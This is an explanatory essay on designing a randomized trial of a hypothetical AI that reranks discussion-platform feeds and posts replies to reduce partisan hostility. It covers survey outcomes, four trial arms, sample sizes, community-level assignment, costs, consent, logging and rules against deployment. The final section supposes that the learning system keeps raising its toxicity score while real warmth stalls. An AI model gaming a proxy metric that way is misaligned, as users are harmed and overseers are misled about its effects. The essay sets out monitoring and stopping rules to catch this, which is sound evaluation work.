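This example uses a hypothetical discussion platform in the United States made up of thousands of communities. Its owner has trained a language model to reorder each user's feed and to post short replies in heated threads. Training rewards the model when its feeds and threads score low for toxicity and when users approve of its replies. The company hopes the system will reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans, and has to decide whether to switch it on for everyone. Real trials have already run into most of the problems that an evaluation of this system would face.

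### Outcomes the system is never trained on

The company should report warmth toward the out-party as its main result and warmth toward people's own party separately. It also needs to measure outcomes that the training does not reward. Stray and colleagues used survey questions that cover most of these outcomes, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registered plan for the same experiment defines a measure of leaving.

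| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Social trust | Whether the person thinks most people can be trusted, from 0 to 100 |
| Support for political violence | How far violence by one's own party is justified, and when threats to the other party's leaders are acceptable |
| Knowledge | Which of five recent political headlines are true, after researchers have altered two or three |
| User experience | Whether the platform recently gave the user a meaningful connection, taught them something useful, affected them badly or showed them something bad for the world |
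| Leaving | The share of users who still visit in month five, compared with month one |

The system should not be trained on any of the survey answers. Engineers can easily optimise for the survey by accident, even if the model never sees an answer, by trying ten versions and keeping the one with the best survey results. The company should therefore choose its version before anyone opens the final survey. It should also survey everyone it assigned to the trial, including people who have left the platform, because otherwise the departure of hostile users would look like an improvement. Toxicity scores can describe what the system did, but the company should still ask people how they feel.

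The company should register the code that turns answers into scores as well as a description of it. Stray and colleagues mistakenly included a polarization question in their planned measure of social trust, so they had to report the result with and without it.

### Four arms

The trial has four groups of users, or arms:

- No change: users keep the current feed and see no replies from the system.
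- Fixed rule: a classifier moves hostile posts down the feed. When a thread passes a set toxicity score, the platform posts one of twenty calm replies, chosen at random, that people wrote in advance.
- Frozen AI: the trained system runs, but nobody updates it during the trial.
- Learning AI: the same system starts from the same version and keeps training on users' reactions.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
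|---|---|
| Fixed rule and no change | Whether a simple, fully known treatment with this aim has any effect |
| Frozen AI and fixed rule | What the model's own choices add |
| Learning AI and frozen AI | What further training changes |
| Frozen AI and no change | The effect of the version the company could launch |

With only the first and last arms, the company might credit the AI for a good result that came mostly from hiding hostile posts, which a much simpler system could do.

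The AI should post about the same number of replies in each of the three active arms, and feeds should load equally fast in all four arms. Stray and colleagues made their server wait 500 milliseconds before returning any feed, including the control group's, so that a slower feed could not explain a difference between groups. This design does not separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the replies. The company could get some evidence on this by withholding replies from a random half of heated threads, although many users would read threads of both kinds.

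### How many people each arm needs

Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the effect is as large as they expect, they have an 80% chance of a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. For two equal groups, the number of people in each is:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the expected effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because both groups' averages contain random error. Since *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

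A baseline survey reduces the required sample. If people's answers before the trial correlate at *r* with their answers afterwards, adjusting for the earlier answers multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². At a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs only 36% as many people. Technology companies make the same adjustment using past behaviour and call it CUPED, which *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) credits to Deng, Xu, Kohavi and Walker.

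| Expected effect (standard deviations) | People per arm | With a baseline survey (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46, a chatbot's immediate effect | 74 | 27 |
| 0.092, if a fifth of that remains after a week | 1,850 | 670 |
| 0.03, a reranked feed | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.015, one feed being half as effective again as another | 69,800 | 25,100 |

A study large enough to detect a chatbot's immediate effect is therefore far too small to show whether the effect lasts. The last row is a bigger problem for the company. If the fixed rule improves warmth by 0.03 standard deviations and the AI by 0.045, telling them apart requires about four times as many people as showing that the fixed rule works. The company should decide in advance what it will do if it cannot tell which is better.

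The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. If it were 0.6, the feed trial would need about 11,200 people per arm instead of 6,300, so it would be worth estimating the correlation first with a small pilot that surveys the same people twice.

In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the standard error of the pooled polarization estimate was 0.012, so they had 80% power only for effects of about 0.034 or more. If the true effect is the 0.027 they found, an identical experiment would have only about a 60% chance of a significant result.

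### When users affect one another

These numbers are valid only if one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. The system's replies violate this condition because everyone in a thread can read them. If the company assigned individual users to arms, people in the no-change group would still see those replies.

Assigning individuals would also fail to measure what the company wants to know, which is what happens when all the feeds change. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes local interventions, which change one person's use while their peers carry on as before, from global ones, which change everyone's. Felton writes about teenagers' mental health, but the distinction applies here too, because a user whose own feed is calmer still argues with people whose feeds are unchanged.

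The better design assigns whole communities. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, showing videos against ethnic hate to X users in Nigeria who had engaged with it. They sorted 73,136 users into 4,253 clusters of accounts that often mentioned one another, and assigned each cluster to treatment or control. They then reversed each individual's assignment with a probability of 0.18, so that some people in both groups had a different assignment from most of their neighbours.

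The campaign reduced hateful posts by 2.5%, but Jahani and colleagues found no sign that participants influenced one another. Participants had little chance to do so, since only 3.39% of the accounts they reposted were in the experiment. The campaign's effects did seem to reach 400 outside accounts that participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of such an account's audience that was treated, participants reposted its hateful posts 2.9% less. Other users reposted them 2.1% less, but this was not significant at the 5% level. Comparing clusters can therefore miss effects that pass through popular accounts. Comparing communities on the invented platform would miss them too if the same politicians posted in every community.

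The company can adapt the second step by leaving the feeds of a random fifth of users unchanged in each treated community. These users still read the system's replies and talk to people with reranked feeds. Suppose they become 0.4 points warmer toward the out-party than users in untreated communities, and their neighbours with reranked feeds become 1 point warmer. Then roughly 0.4 points of the neighbours' change come from the community and 0.6 from their own feeds. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* notes that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in a linear model.

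Assigning communities costs sample size because people in the same community tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by this factor:

inflation = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here, *m* is the number of people surveyed per community. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities, after adjusting for the baseline survey. With 100 people per community and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so each arm needs about 12,500 people in 125 communities instead of 6,300 people. With an ICC of 0.05, each arm needs about 37,400 people in 374 communities. Even at an ICC of 0.01, a trial with fewer than about 63 communities per arm could not reach the same precision, however many people it surveyed in each.

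### The arm that keeps learning

A learning system causes a different kind of interference, through its training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test in which a new algorithm promoted recently published content in some countries while others kept the usual algorithm. People in the untreated countries also engaged more with the promoted content the more their country's content overlapped with that of the treated countries. The usual algorithm had apparently learned from data that the new one produced.

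Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) analyse a "greedy" algorithm that always repeats whatever has worked best so far. It can get stuck on a poor choice when it runs alone, but in a test with shared data it learns from the other algorithm's experiments without losing performance by experimenting itself. Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users and suspecting a reversed result if overall performance gets worse.

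The invented company can avoid most of this by training the learning arm only on data from its own communities. The frozen AI and the fixed rule do not learn, so nothing can leak into them through training. But an algorithm with less data performs worse, as Brennan and colleagues also found in their simulations. The learning arm would therefore probably improve more slowly in the trial than on the whole platform, and any bad behavior it learns might also take longer to appear.

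Another problem is that a single learning system has only one history. An early run of successful jokes might lead it to joke for months, while an identical copy learned to ask questions. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) shows that standard estimates from such trials can fail to replicate if the learned policies do not. The company could run ten separate copies, each in twelve or thirteen communities, and compare them. If they learned very different behaviour, the average would be a poor guide to what an eleventh copy would do. This too would slow learning, because each copy would have only a tenth of the arm's data, but I think the comparison is worth it.

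### Duration and follow-up

The trial should begin with at least two weeks in which nothing changes, as Stray and colleagues' trial did, and then run for six months. They cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Felton points out that a few weeks without social media could have a smaller effect than a few years, or a larger one if the benefit wears off. The same uncertainty applies to a new feed, and surveys at one, three and six months would show whether the effect grows or fades.

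At six months, the company should switch the system off in a random half of the treated communities and survey everyone again a month later. This would show whether the effect depends on the system continuing to run. The surveys should also not all fall near an election.

Long trials lose participants. Piccardi and colleagues kept 1,256 of 1,662 qualified participants (76%) through a ten-day study, while only 3,739 of Stray and colleagues' 9,386 (40%) answered the final survey. Many of Stray and colleagues' participants had been confused about when they would be paid, and the team would now explain payment more clearly and send monthly updates. Simple mistakes matter too. Because of a bug, only a third of users received emails about the pre-election survey until the day before the vote, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*.

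### What it would cost

Before that experiment, Stray budgeted about $60,000 to test each algorithm on 1,500 people, plus almost $600,000 in fixed costs (*Large-scale RCT testing of AI effects on 2024 election*). The budget allowed about $20 to recruit each person, but recruitment cost about $50 per person during the election campaign, plus a payment of $10–15 to each participant. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge update, the whole project cost almost $1 million, including more than $400,000 for software, and about 50 people worked on it.

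Recruitment and survey payments came to over $400,000, or at least $107 for each completed final survey. At that rate, the invented trial's four arms of 12,500 would cost outside researchers about $5.3 million, excluding software development. They might not find enough people however much they paid, because Stray and colleagues say they had essentially saturated the US market research industry for a few weeks. Without the baseline survey, the trial would cost almost three times as much.

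The platform could do it much more cheaply, since it already has the users and controls the feed. At $10 a survey, a baseline survey and four later ones from 50,000 people would cost $2.5 million, plus payments for surveys completed by people who later drop out.

The cheaper route makes the evaluation less independent. Meta paid for the 2020 election studies, and Michael Wagner said in an interview with Tech Policy Press (*Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*) that the company did not let researchers propose changes that needed new engineering. The hypothetical company should let an outside group hold the survey data, run the registered analysis and publish the result whatever it is.

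### Consent

The company should ask users for consent before it assigns their communities to arms, so that their decision to take part cannot depend on the arm. It can tell them that an AI system may reorder their feed and post replies, but leave out what result it expects. People who have not joined the trial will also read the replies, so to avoid covert testing like that on r/changemyview, the company also needs the moderators' agreement, a notice in each community and a label on every reply.

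People who consent will differ from those who refuse. If its privacy rules allow, the company can compare the two groups' past activity and give more weight to participants who resemble the people who refused. This corrects only for differences that appear in the records. Someone who refuses because they distrust AI may react differently from a participant with the same posting history.

### Logs and retests

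For every action, the system should record the situation, the action, the probability it had assigned to that action, and the model version. The company can then see whether the system still behaves as it did in the trial. *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2023) describes how a learning system's behaviour can move steadily away from the policy that researchers want to evaluate.

Since almost every reply will be new, the company can sort replies by features rather than exact wording, such as whether they joke, agree with the user, criticise a party or state a fact. Suppose 2% of the frozen system's replies criticised the user's own party, and 40% of a later version's replies do. If each of the 6,300 people in a simple trial had seen one reply, only 126 would have seen such criticism. The trial would be weak evidence about the new version, even if the new version's average toxicity score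 were the same. A reasonable rule is to pause the system when more than 5% of a week's replies belong to types that made up less than 1% of replies in the trial.

Updates need a similar rule. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), about a medical system, treats any substantial change to the model, prompts, data source or matching policy as a new version that needs retesting. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) describes a compromise between locked models and constant learning: the system changes only in numbered steps that evaluators can check. For the invented platform, this would mean freezing a copy of the learning system every few months and testing it before launch.

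A full trial for each update would be too expensive. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose reusing old results for patients about whom the old and new models agree, and recruiting new patients mainly where they differ. The saving depends on how often the models agree. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, recruitment fell by 46.6% because two models trained to predict cancer risk shared that proportion of their highest-risk cases. A model trained to assess breast density shared only 2.5% with the newer risk model, so reusing its results would save very little.

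The method suits a feed less well than a screening decision, because a patient either gets the extra scan or doesn't, while two rankers will rarely produce the same feed for six months. Nercessian and colleagues also assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another, and that the population and its response to treatment have stayed stable. That stability is doubtful after an election. The company could use old results to justify a smaller retest after a minor update, but it should run a full trial if it changes what the system is trained to do. If it permanently kept some communities without the system, every retest would have a control group.

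### Results that would count against deployment

The company should publish its decision rules before the trial starts. Any of these results should stop or change the launch:

- After six months, the frozen AI has not clearly raised warmth toward the out-party compared with no change. This would not prove that the system is useless, but the company is the one proposing to change everyone's feed.
- The thermometer gap has narrowed mainly because people like their own party less.
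- Support for violence has risen, more users have left, or trust, knowledge or user experience has fallen.
- The frozen AI has not clearly beaten the fixed rule. If the fixed rule works, the company should launch that instead, because its behaviour is easier to predict.
- In the learning arm, toxicity scores keep improving while warmth stalls or another outcome gets worse. The company should then turn off the learning, even if the frozen version passes every other test.

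The third rule needs a threshold, because a trial cannot show that a harm is exactly zero. Suppose the company requires the 95% confidence interval to exclude any harm above 0.05 standard deviations. With the equivalent of 6,300 independent people per arm and a baseline correlation of 0.5, a harmless system would pass on any one outcome about 90% of the time. But it would pass on all four survey outcomes only about 66% of the time if their errors were independent. The company should therefore run a longer trial if an interval includes both zero and a harm above the threshold. It should stop the launch if an interval lies entirely on the harmful side of zero.
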